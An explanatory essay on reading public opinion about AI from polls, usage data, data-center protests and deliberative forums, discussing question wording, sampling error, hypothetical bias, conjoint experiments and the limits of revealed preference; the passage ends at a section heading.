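# What the public wants from AI: weighing surveys, behavior, protest and deliberation when they disagree

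## What would it mean to know what the public wants from AI?

Governments and AI companies learn what the public wants from artificial intelligence (AI) mainly from surveys, records of what people use and buy, protest, and organized deliberation, in which a sample of the public studies an issue before giving an opinion. In the United States these sources disagree, so a company or legislature that wants to follow the public can find support for conflicting policies. In an October 2026 poll, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). Yet 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, according to a survey that summer (Rutgers, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*). Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data centers, the large computing sites on which AI runs,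 in the first three months of 2026 (Data Center Watch, *Q1 2026*, 2026). But after a sample of Americans spent a weekend discussing chatbots in October 2023, the share who saw AI's impact as positive rose from 49.8% to 54.4% (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024).

### Four signals

Surveys, behavior, protest and deliberation are all signals, meaning observable evidence of what people want. They differ in who produces them, what that person gives up to do so, and which question they help answer.

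Answering a survey takes a few minutes. In *The Citizen as Respondent*, the political scientist Sidney Verba (1996) argued that this ease is the survey's great merit, because answering takes no money, skill or connections and the pollster comes to the citizen. Surveys therefore pick up people whom officials would otherwise never hear from. A survey records a stated preference, which is what a person says they want when asked. But someone else chose the question, and the respondent may never have considered it before. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) reports a long-standing objection from sociologists that polled "public opinion" is an artifact, a blend of informed and uninformed answers to questions that could have been framed differently.

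When people open a chatbot, pay for it or cancel it, the company logs the event. Analysts use these records to infer revealed preferences, which are what people's choices are taken to show about what they want. Economists like this evidence because choosing means giving up money, time or another option. But it shows only which of the available options suits someone now. The philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that revealed preferences give reliable information only about choices people meet in real life. No shopper has faced a choice between today's AI industry and a slower one. Some use is also hardly a choice, since 31% of employed adults in the Rutgers survey said their job requires AI.

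Protesters express their views without being asked and choose their own question, usually whether to accept a particular project. They give up evenings, do organizing work and sometimes pay legal fees. Data Center Watch counted 833 groups opposing data centers across 49 states in early 2026. A referendum falls between a protest and a survey because officials set the wording and every ballot counts equally, but voters decide whether to turn out.

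Deliberation requires the most from each participant. In the spring of 2026, Snohomish County, north of Seattle, convened 29 residents for three weekends to discuss how the county should use AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that organizers mailed thousands of invitations, chose a demographically representative group from those who replied, provided childcare and paid each member $500. In a deliberative poll, which is more standardized, researchers survey a recruited sample, give it balanced briefing materials, small-group discussion and a chance to question experts, then survey it again. They usually also survey a control group that gets no briefing, discussion or access to experts. The result is meant to be considered opinion, the views people hold after learning about an issue and discussing it.

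| Signal | Who produces it | Cost to the person | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | A pollster writes the questions and a sample answers | A few minutes | What do you say you want, when asked in these words? |
| Behavior | Users and buyers act and companies keep the records | Money, time, the alternative given up | Which available option suits me now? |
| Protest | Opponents or supporters organize themselves | Evenings, skills, sometimes money | Will we accept this project or policy? |
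| Deliberation | A convener recruits and briefs a sample | A weekend or more, sometimes paid | What would the public think if it had studied this? |

The last column deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because whoever convenes a deliberation also sets its agenda. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part in a November 2025 forum on AI agents (software that carries out tasks for a user). Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question prompts participants to say whether agents should exist. In Snohomish, some members wanted more time on the environmental effects of data centers, but facilitators kept steering them back to what the county controls directly. The dissenters wrote their own environmental recommendations outside the sessions, and the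 final report included them as an appendix.

### What the wish is about

A hypothetical claims clerk at an insurance company uses a chatbot every working day because it drafts letters faster than she does and her manager expects her to use it. When a pollster calls, she says the government should regulate AI strictly. That evening she signs a petition against a data center planned for the field behind her street. The chatbot company counts her as a loyal user, the pollster as a supporter of regulation, and the county as an opponent of AI infrastructure. Someone comparing these records might conclude that she doesn't know what she wants.

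But her three acts concern three different things. When she uses the chatbot, she acts as a consumer, choosing the available tool that suits her. When she answers the pollster about regulation, she acts as a citizen, judging what rules would be good for society, including rules for companies she will never deal with. She can want stricter rules and still use the chatbot, just as a person can want a lower speed limit and still drive. Giving it up alone would not change the AI industry and would leave her slower than her colleagues. When she signs the petition, she is trying to avoid local problems, such as noise or pressure on the water supply, and she might be content with the same building in an industrial park forty miles away.

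She may also hold a fourth kind of view, a value that should guide how the system behaves. She could think that a chatbot writing to customers should tell them it is a machine, even if no law required it and customers preferred the letters without the notice.

Some people in the survey data resemble her. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and found that about 6% used AI every day both at work and at home. Of these heavy users, 74% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of all respondents, though heavy users were noticeably less keen on slowing AI down. Local interests can also change while general judgments stay the same. In a summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), opposition to a data center near home had risen 12 points in four months, to 61%, while the share expecting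 AI to affect the country badly over ten years had stayed at 39%.

A person contradicts herself only if she judges the same thing differently while in the same role. If the clerk said she would pay a certain amount extra for a chatbot that cites its sources, then turned down that offer at that price, she would be contradicting herself. Much of the apparent inconsistency in public opinion on AI is not contradiction in this sense.

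Values are the hardest of the four to read from any signal, and researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want or as the systems should, have argued about this for years. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists a user's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values as six things a system might be aligned with. It notes that in practice developers rely heavily on preferences, including clicks, although a preference can rest on bad information, do harm, or be adaptive, meaning that a person has adjusted their wants to what they can get. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes treating preferences as evidence of people's values rather than as a substitute for them, because people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons.

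The remaining question is whether values or preferences should give way when they clash. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises alignment work for seldom separating the two, and discusses one proposal for ordering them, "personalisation within bounds", in which users adjust a model to their liking within limits set by a community. Under that scheme, the clerk's taste would determine the tone of her letters but not whether the chatbot may pose as a human.

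### Which public

"The public" may mean the people who use AI, the people who live beside it, the voters of a country, or everyone it affects. These groups only partly overlap.

Users are the easiest group to reach, because companies can already contact them. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer talked with Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Because all of them had chosen Claude, the study mostly misses people who tried it and disliked it, or who never wanted a chatbot.

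A national majority against data centers is easy to confuse with a majority among the people who live where a company wants to build one. Only 8% of people who oppose data centers know of one near their home, according to a poll in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), which suggests that most of the opposition in national polls does not come from neighbors. But people can live near a data center without knowing it, and the figure would be more informative alongside the same figure for supporters, who may be no more likely to have one nearby.

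Researchers sometimes ask two publics about the same rule. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* had 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberate on Colorado's law on automated decisions. Coloradans elect the legislature that writes the law. People elsewhere may work for companies that have to comply with it, or live in states that might copy it. Statistics cannot determine which group's view should prevail if they disagree.

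People abroad mostly get no say. Chang and colleagues report that Meta picked the four countries for the 2023 forum (Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States), all of which have many Meta users. The 2025 forum on agents covered the United States and India. A decision about how a chatbot behaves by default applies in every country where people use it, and it can also affect people who never use it, such as a job applicant whom an employer's system screens out. Economists call such effects on people who did not make the choice externalities, and user data and national polls both tend to miss them.

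### Who gets counted, and how much they care

Even a signal from the right public on the right question can mislead because of sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and the population it comes from. For a simple random sample of *n* people and an opinion that splits them about evenly, the usual 95% margin in percentage points is roughly 98 divided by the square root of *n*. A survey of 1,320 people therefore has a margin of about 2.7 points, and a group of 29 has one of about 18. Anthropic reports a margin of ±0.6 points nationally for its survey of 51,993 people, and ±9.1 in Wyoming. Both are wider than the simple formula gives, probably because the pollster weighted the answers, counting some people more than others to match the census.

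Small assemblies also have a more practical problem, which is that a single vote can decide the result. Snohomish's assembly required 80% support to pass a recommendation, and a proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments got 79%. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, and one more would have passed it.

Selection bias is the error that arises when the people who answer, buy or turn up differ from the public they are taken to represent. A bigger sample does not fix it. In the American part of the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,082 people, of whom 1,357 expressed interest in taking part. It invited 968 of these, and 393 finished. YouGov then weighted the participants by age, gender, race and education. Weighting corrects imbalances in those traits, but if people curious about AI were more willing to give up a weekend,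 it cannot fully correct for that.

Verba held that good surveys largely avoid this problem because respondents do not select themselves, though he noted that refusals at major American academic surveys had already risen from under 10% to between 25% and 30%. Polling has since moved further from the equal chance of selection that he valued. YouGov uses panels that people choose to join, and the Rutgers team used an online sample with quotas, a method Verba rejected in its older, interviewer-led form. Pollsters weight such samples with some skill, but weighting does not restore an equal chance of selection.

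People who protest are far less representative of the public. Verba reported that about 90% of Americans with advanced education and professional jobs plan meetings and give presentations, compared with around 5% of workers with a high school education and lower-status jobs. So a resident who misses a zoning hearing may not care, or may care a great deal but work nights.

Protest conveys intensity, or how strongly people hold a preference, which a simple headcount misses. Surveys can also measure intensity by offering graded answers. In the ABC News poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good, a far more lopsided result than the overall split of 57% to 42%. Intensity is hard to judge from protest because turnout at a hearing also depends on people's free time and know-how.

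Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, for instance when they vote. It is easily confused with intensity, but someone who detests AI may still choose a candidate based on rent or health care. An issue also can't matter much to people who have barely heard of it. Navigator Research, a polling project, found in 2026 that most Americans were hearing little about data centers, and that Americans split almost evenly between supporting one locally, opposing it and being unsure. Such loosely held opinions may shift a lot once a developer files for a permit.

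### Evidence and authority

Every signal therefore raises two questions: what it is evidence of, and how much authority it should have, meaning how far a developer or government should follow it.

A vote can have authority even if it measures public opinion poorly. A referendum with low turnout may be a poor measurement, and *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* says that a good random sample of people who deliberate is likely to represent the same population better. The referendum can still be binding because every voter had the chance to take part, whereas the 29 Snohomish residents could only advise their council. Conversely, a company may know very precisely which answers its users click on, but Gabriel's paper finds no clear reason why those choices should have authority over what an AI system ought to do.

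*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* observes that considered opinion describes a hypothetical public, better informed than the real one. A council that follows its civic assembly can claim, at best, that residents would agree if they too had spent three weekends on the subject, but the residents who vote in the next election will not have done so.

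## How much do survey answers about AI depend on the question?

Between 9% and 50% of Americans gave a favorable answer about AI in 2026, depending on what pollsters asked. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 52% of adults in June felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% more excited, and 37% both equally. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% thought AI does more harm than good, 9% more good than harm, and 52% equal amounts of each. In the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos, 57% of respondents called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally.

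Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five national surveys from 2026 and found more negative than positive answers in every one. The table shows four of them, plus the personal question from the October poll, which drew as many positive answers as negative ones. However, in a March Quinnipiac University poll described in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, so people don't always judge AI more favorably when they think of themselves.

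| Poll (2026) | What people judged | Favorable | Middle answer | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Growing use of AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Gallup, May | AI's harm and good to society | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac, March | AI's harm and good in their own daily lives | 34% | – | 55% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | AI's effect on society | 42% | – | 57% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | AI's effect on them personally | 50% | – | 49% |

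Much of the difference between survey results comes from whether people are offered a middle answer. If Pew's respondents had been asked the October question about society and had split the same way, 57% "bad" to 42% "good", about 33 of the 37 points in the middle would have gone to "good" and only about 5 to "bad". This comparison is rough because the wordings differ, but it suggests that many people who choose a middle answer lean favorable when they have to pick a side. Anyone who quotes Pew's 9% as the share of Americans who like AI leaves these people out.

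Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries in 2025, and people who felt more excited than concerned were not the largest group in any of them. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly excited. A year later, a Gallup poll of 37 countries, conducted with Microsoft, seemed to find the opposite. Positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of them, as Chalfant (2026) reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to Gault (2026) in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*. The two surveys covered different sets of countries and also asked different questions. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, while Gallup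 asked about each feeling separately, so a person could report several. Gallup also left out people who had never heard of AI.

The rough ranking of countries by concern about AI varies less across surveys than the levels of concern do. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that only Italy matched the American level of concern in Pew's 2025 survey, while the level was 16% in South Korea and 19% in India. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, finds people in Asia and Latin America more excited on average and people in Europe and North America more nervous. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), which covers 37 countries, also finds concern most widespread in high-income countries.

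Knowing which country a respondent lives in does little to predict their opinion. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyzed about 42,000 answers from 29 countries on job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation, and the rest was among people in the same country. Generalizing by region is also unreliable. The Philippines had the highest concern on all three questions, while Japan and South Korea were consistently comfortable with the cars and the surgery.

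### How people arrive at an answer

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that on most issues people have a set of considerations, or reasons to lean one way or the other, many of which conflict, rather than a ready-made opinion. When asked a question, people average the few considerations that come to mind and pick an answer based on the result. Things they have heard or thought about recently are more likely to come to mind.

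Suppose the claims clerk from the previous section has ten considerations about AI. Six are favorable (it drafts her letters, it explained her mother's diagnosis) and four are unfavorable (it might take her job, it once invented a policy clause). A pollster asks whether AI is good or bad, and three of the ten come to mind. If all ten are equally likely to come to mind, at least two of the three will be favorable in 80 of the 120 possible combinations, so she has a two-in-three chance of saying "good". If the pollster asks again next month, there is a 44% chance that her two answers will differ, even though her beliefs haven't changed.

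If the pollster has just asked about layoffs, job loss is certain to be one of the three. She will then say "good" only if the other two are both favorable, which happens in 15 of 36 draws, or 42% of the time. In a large sample, random differences in what people recall mostly cancel out, but the effect of the layoffs question remains because every respondent heard it.

Zaller and Feldman tested the model on American interviews from 1987, in which interviewers asked people what came to mind as they answered questions about government spending and similar issues. Many mentioned reasons on both sides, and those people gave less stable answers when interviewed again. Gallup saw similar ambivalence about AI while preparing its global survey. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe 48 trial interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United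 Kingdom, which included a draft question on whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried. One Indian participant answered "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Others wanted to separate their own prospects from other people's, or the present from the future, and Gallup dropped the either/or question.

Some survey answers may not reflect an opinion at all. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many changed sides between interviews, in no consistent direction. Converse concluded from this that most had no real opinion and were answering more or less at random, and he later called such answers non-attitudes. Critics replied that people who do have views can also change their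 answers when a question is vague. A third possibility is that people change their answers because they are ambivalent, like Zaller and Feldman's respondents.

Poll users need to know whether respondents are ambivalent or have no attitude, because an ambivalent person has reasons a policymaker could address, while someone with no attitude has no preference to follow. Polls on AI rarely let a reader tell the two apart. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that between 41% and 45% of respondents in France, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Poland gave a neutral or "don't know" answer on the merits of AI, and takes this to mean that those publics have not yet formed a view. That is true of some respondents, but others may have thought hard and answered "neutral" because they see both sides. In the United States, Kennedy (2025), in *From political speeches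 to songs, how would Americans react*, found that many people gave no opinion in either direction when asked how they would feel on learning that AI had helped make things like speeches and songs.

Whether people have used AI doesn't reliably indicate whether they have an opinion about it. Lau and Nugroho found that many people who had heard of AI but never used it gave reasoned answers, though we can't tell from 48 interviews how common that is.

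### Why Ipsos and Pew disagreed in 2025

In 2025 Ipsos found American adults almost evenly split on whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks, 42% to 41%. The same year, Pew found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. Journalists cited both results as the state of public opinion.

The Ipsos and Pew questions differ in at least three ways. Ipsos asked whether people agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", which brings to mind things a person can buy, while Pew asked about a trend, the increased use of AI in daily life. Ipsos asked for a judgment and Pew for a feeling, and someone can judge a product useful while feeling uneasy about where it leads. Pew also offered the option "equally concerned and excited", which 38% chose. Agree-or-disagree questions have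 another weakness, because some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read.

To learn what Ipsos's respondents might have been thinking, the research firm Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults on October 30, 2025, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had in mind. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports that most had pictured chatbots, and some had pictured virtual assistants, fitness trackers or medical tools. The larger division was between people who considered only AI's effects on individuals and the 36% who also considered its effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance. Of those who considered only individuals, 62% agreed that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and 10% disagreed, compared with 31% and 39% of those who also considered society.

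This fits Zaller and Feldman's model well, but it does not explain the Ipsos result, though Second Raven says it does. Overall, Second Raven found 50% agreeing and 20% disagreeing, while Ipsos found 42% and 41%. Differences in what people had in mind cannot fully explain that gap. Even if all 500 respondents had considered society, disagreement would have been 39% by Second Raven's numbers, still below the 41% Ipsos found among a public presumably thinking about both. The samples or the answer options must have contributed too.

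The interviews also don't establish that thinking about society made people more negative. Respondents gave their reasons after their answers, and someone who already disliked AI may have mentioned job losses to justify it. A better test would randomly assign people to consider society or themselves first. The October 2026 poll provides a partial check because it asked the same people both questions. In that poll, 57% gave an unfavorable answer about society and 49% about themselves, a difference of 8 points, compared with 29 points in Second Raven's results. Second Raven also sells AI-assisted interviews, which gives it a financial interest in its article's conclusion that standard surveys need them.

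Naming a particular use of AI leaves respondents less to guess about what a question means. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI in tasks like diagnosis and treatment and 30% were comfortable, but people were much more open to AI translating for patients than deciding insurance claims. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, concluded that people tend to accept AI where it seems to add to human abilities and resist it where it seems to replace human judgment or threaten rights. A single question about "AI" combines all these uses, and each respondent decides how much each one counts.

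### When an answer costs nothing

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would do or pay and what they do when the choice is real. Economists have measured it mostly with prices. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), James Murphy and colleagues gathered 28 studies that compared stated with real payments. In the median comparison, people said they would pay 1.35 times what they paid. The average ratio was 2.6 because a few gaps were very large.

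Researchers can shrink the gap in several ways. They can warn people beforehand that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, a technique called cheap talk, though it has worked better in some studies than others. They can ask how certain each person is and count an unsure "yes" as a "no". They can also credibly tell people that the results will influence a decision and that they would then have to pay. A company studying demand for a chatbot that cites its sources could go further and sell it to a few randomly chosen respondents at the stated price.

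Survey answers about public policy are harder to check against behavior, because the comparison is with a vote rather than a purchase. In *Is Hypothetical Bias Universal?*, Robert Johnston (2006) compared survey answers about a proposed public water supply in a Rhode Island village with the results of a binding referendum on it, and found no significant difference. But those residents knew what they would get and what their household would pay.

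Most polls on AI policy don't ask people to weigh trade-offs. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of respondents wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. This is good evidence that few Americans want AI companies left alone. But a legislator can't learn from it whether the 66% would accept higher prices or wait a year for a better medical tool in exchange for more regulation, and some of them would surely refuse.

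### Making people choose between regulations

A conjoint experiment asks people to choose between packages of features that researchers vary at random, so respondents must make trade-offs. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed pairs of hypothetical AI regulations to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each of the eight possible proposals put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents considered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare in turn. For each, they read a balanced account of benefits and risks, picked the proposal they preferred, and rated both.

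The researchers measured the weight of a feature by how often people chose proposals that contained it, whatever their other features. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Respondents always chose one proposal from a pair, so the two rates must average 50%, which means they were about 56% and 44%. These rates understate the preference. If the features of the two proposals varied independently, both proposals had the same objective in half the pairs, and there the objective could not affect the choice. In the other half, safety must have won by roughly 62% to 38%.

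The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. On average, people preferred government to company authority and international to national rules, but countries differed. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. Safety came out ahead in all seven countries, although the difference in China was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

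Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current policy in the major powers is out of line with what citizens want, American policy most of all. The evidence that people prefer safety is strong, but it gives weaker support to this conclusion about policy. The questions didn't specify what people would give up for "safety" or "innovation", so they were choosing more between two attractive words than between a delayed drug and a prevented accident. The average can also misrepresent the majority. Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that conjoint averages combine how many people prefer a feature with how strongly they prefer it. If 40% of people always decide based on safety, while 60% mildly prefer innovation but usually decide on other grounds, safety can win more often even though most people prefer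 innovation.

Swiss citizenship referendums provided an unusually good test of whether conjoint answers predict real decisions. Some Swiss municipalities used to vote by secret ballot on individual foreigners' applications for citizenship, and voters received leaflets describing each applicant. For *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (2015), Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto asked Swiss citizens to decide on invented applicants with the same kinds of traits, such as origin and education. They compared each trait's effect in the survey with its effect in the referendums. The design that showed two applicants side by side was the most accurate, with estimates typically within about two percentage points of the real effects. Estimates from a sample of students were much less accurate.

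This is reassuring about how much weight people give to different features. It is less informative about overall support, because a design that makes people pick one of two applicants fixes the acceptance rate at half. The Swiss voters also knew what citizenship meant, and their leaflets looked much like the survey. Respondents to an AI survey lack that familiarity with the subject, and no voter has yet received a similar leaflet listing the features of an AI law.

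### Who pays for the poll, and who answers it

Polling on California's SB 1047 shows how much a poll sponsor's wording can shift the result. The 2024 bill would have required safety protocols and audits from developers of large AI models. A poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favor and 46% against. In the question, the Chamber told respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats".

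The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, had published polls showing wide support for the bill, and critics attacked its wording too. It then wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a policy researcher skeptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it, after a description that included arguments from both sides. That is much closer to what advocates had claimed than to the Chamber's figure. But even in this poll the margin depended on the question. When people were asked which side's arguments they agreed with more, supporters led by 54% to 28%. When the question named prominent backers and critics, among them Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, supporters led by 48% to 33%.

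Writing the questions with an opponent is a good remedy that more sponsors could adopt, but private sponsors would still be free to withhold results they dislike. Navigator Research publishes advice on political messaging alongside its polls, and Microsoft, which sells AI, is Gallup's partner in the global survey. Such interests don't by themselves make a poll wrong. Readers can judge these polls if they have the full questionnaire and the order of the questions, which matter more than who sponsored the poll.

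It has also become harder to know whether a person is answering. Many online polls pay members of opt-in panels small sums to answer. Roser excluded such polls, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to a panel recruited at random, 3% agreed. Careless or dishonest answers inflate rare opinions most. If 5% of responses are random picks between yes and no, an opinion that 3% of people hold will appear at 5.4%, while one that 52% hold will still appear at about 52%.

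Programs can now give coherent survey answers rather than random ones. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, the political scientist Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that kept a consistent persona and passed 99.8% of attention checks, the questions pollsters use to catch bots and inattentive people. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 such answers would have been enough to change the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

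That shows what is possible but gives little indication of how often it happens. The best evidence on actual use is about people who get help from AI. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, 2025) found that about a third of participants on Prolific, an online platform for research studies, admitted using AI to answer open-ended questions. Nobody has a good estimate of how many respondents in commercial panels are fully automated. Panels recruited by mail to randomly chosen addresses are much harder to infiltrate because a bot cannot sign itself up, but a real member could still have a chatbot answer a survey. Several polls in this section, including AIPI's, used online panels without that protection. Polls about AI are likely affected too, since people who automate their answers are probably keener on AI than average.

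### What holds up when the wording changes

Repeating a question exactly is the simplest way to guard against wording effects, because any bias from the wording should be about the same each time. Pew and Gallup ask very different questions, and both show young Americans becoming more negative about AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were mainly concerned rose from 39% to 55% in Pew's surveys, and the share who saw more harm than good rose from 27% to 47% in Gallup's. Two independent series that move together are much better evidence than the level of either one alone.

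The survey series agree less about adults as a whole. Pew's measure of concern rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since. The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. It is unclear whether Americans became more positive about AI for a while or switched between answering "more harm" and "equal" while staying just as worried.

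The jump after 2022 is probably real, because researchers found a similar change in Switzerland. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) gave the same questionnaire to about 1,500 Swiss residents in early 2022 and another 1,500 in the summer of 2023. Both groups first read the same definition of AI. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in various kinds of decisions rose from 23% to 30%. The chatbot ChatGPT launched between the two surveys and is an obvious possible cause, but two surveys cannot rule out others. Such repeated surveys are scarce, according to *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the field by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025).

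Differences between groups tend to persist when the wording changes, but their size varies. In the October poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were negative about AI, compared with 56% and 49% in Pew's. Age differences are less consistent. Adults under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society in October, but people over 65 were the most concerned on Pew's question.

Surveys are less informative about trade-offs. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Almost anyone can endorse both aims, so the answers don't show what people would want if a company could keep its workers only by giving up a profitable tool.

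It is also hard to tell from survey answers how strongly people feel. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A person can be "somewhat concerned" about something they consider very unlikely, though Roser treats the 73% as the share who believe there is such a risk. Three weeks later, ABC News reported that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. The two figures are compatible, and a campaigner could honestly quote either, but neither measures how many people would change their vote over this risk.

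Technical detail may be the hardest thing to handle in a poll. The jointly written question on SB 1047 ran to nearly 150 words and still left out which models the bill covered and what an audit would involve. Reading it also gave respondents a short briefing that most Californians never got.

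## What does using, buying or abandoning an AI product show?

The theory of revealed preference comes from the economist Paul Samuelson's *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938). If someone picks A when they could have afforded B, an observer can infer that they prefer A to B. Samuelson wanted to explain demand without guessing at what people were thinking, so he assumed only that their choices are consistent, meaning that someone who picks A when they can afford B won't pick B at another time when they can afford A.

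Suppose the claims clerk has $20 a month to spend on herself. A chatbot subscription costs $20 and a music service $12, and she buys the chatbot. By Samuelson's rule, she prefers the chatbot to the music. If the prices then swap and she buys the music for $20, her two choices conflict. Her tastes may have changed, or something other than taste may have driven one of the choices, and the rule gives no way to tell which.

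A choice shows what a person wants only if it is consistent and the person has a real alternative, knows what each option will bring, is free of pressure, and bears the downsides. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that even under these conditions, choices reflect more than preference. His *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) describes a guest who takes an apple when the bowl holds two but politely leaves the last one. By Samuelson's rule, the guest prefers an apple to nothing and also nothing to the same apple. Sen's earlier essay *Rational Fools* (1977) uses "commitment" to mean choosing, out of duty, something one expects to be worse for oneself. People also act out of habit and on beliefs that may be false.

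### Use that nobody quite chose

Much AI use fails at least one of these conditions. The clerk's manager expects her to use a chatbot, and nearly one in three workers in the Rutgers survey have jobs that require AI. The clerk's daily log-in shows that she would rather use the chatbot than annoy her manager. She may also like it, but we would have evidence of that if she kept using it after her manager stopped asking.

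Defaults also weaken the inference. Google and Microsoft have built AI into search and office software, and a person who scrolls past an AI summary to reach the links below may still count as having used it. A federal judge found in 2024 that Google had paid $26.3 billion in a single year under deals that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google would have had little reason to pay this if people simply sought out the search engine they liked best. The share of people who keep an AI feature after being shown how to turn it off would be more informative than total use.

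Most chatbot users also pay no money. Using a free product shows only that someone values it more than the time and data they give up for it. Few users can judge what the data is worth, because they don't know what the company will do with it. Some of the data isn't theirs. When the clerk pastes in a customer's letter, she gives up some of the customer's privacy.

Knowledge of long-run effects may be the hardest condition to meet. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, some of whom used a standard chatbot for math practice. Those students solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without it, but scored 17% worse on a later unaided exam. They did not notice that they had learned less, so a company watching their practice sessions would have seen satisfied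 users.

Habit can also make people use a product more than they would like. The Hamilton Project (2026), a policy group at the Brookings Institution, reports a field experiment in which self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for about a third of social media use. The share for chatbots could be much lower, since people often open them to finish a task and then leave.

### What chatbot logs record

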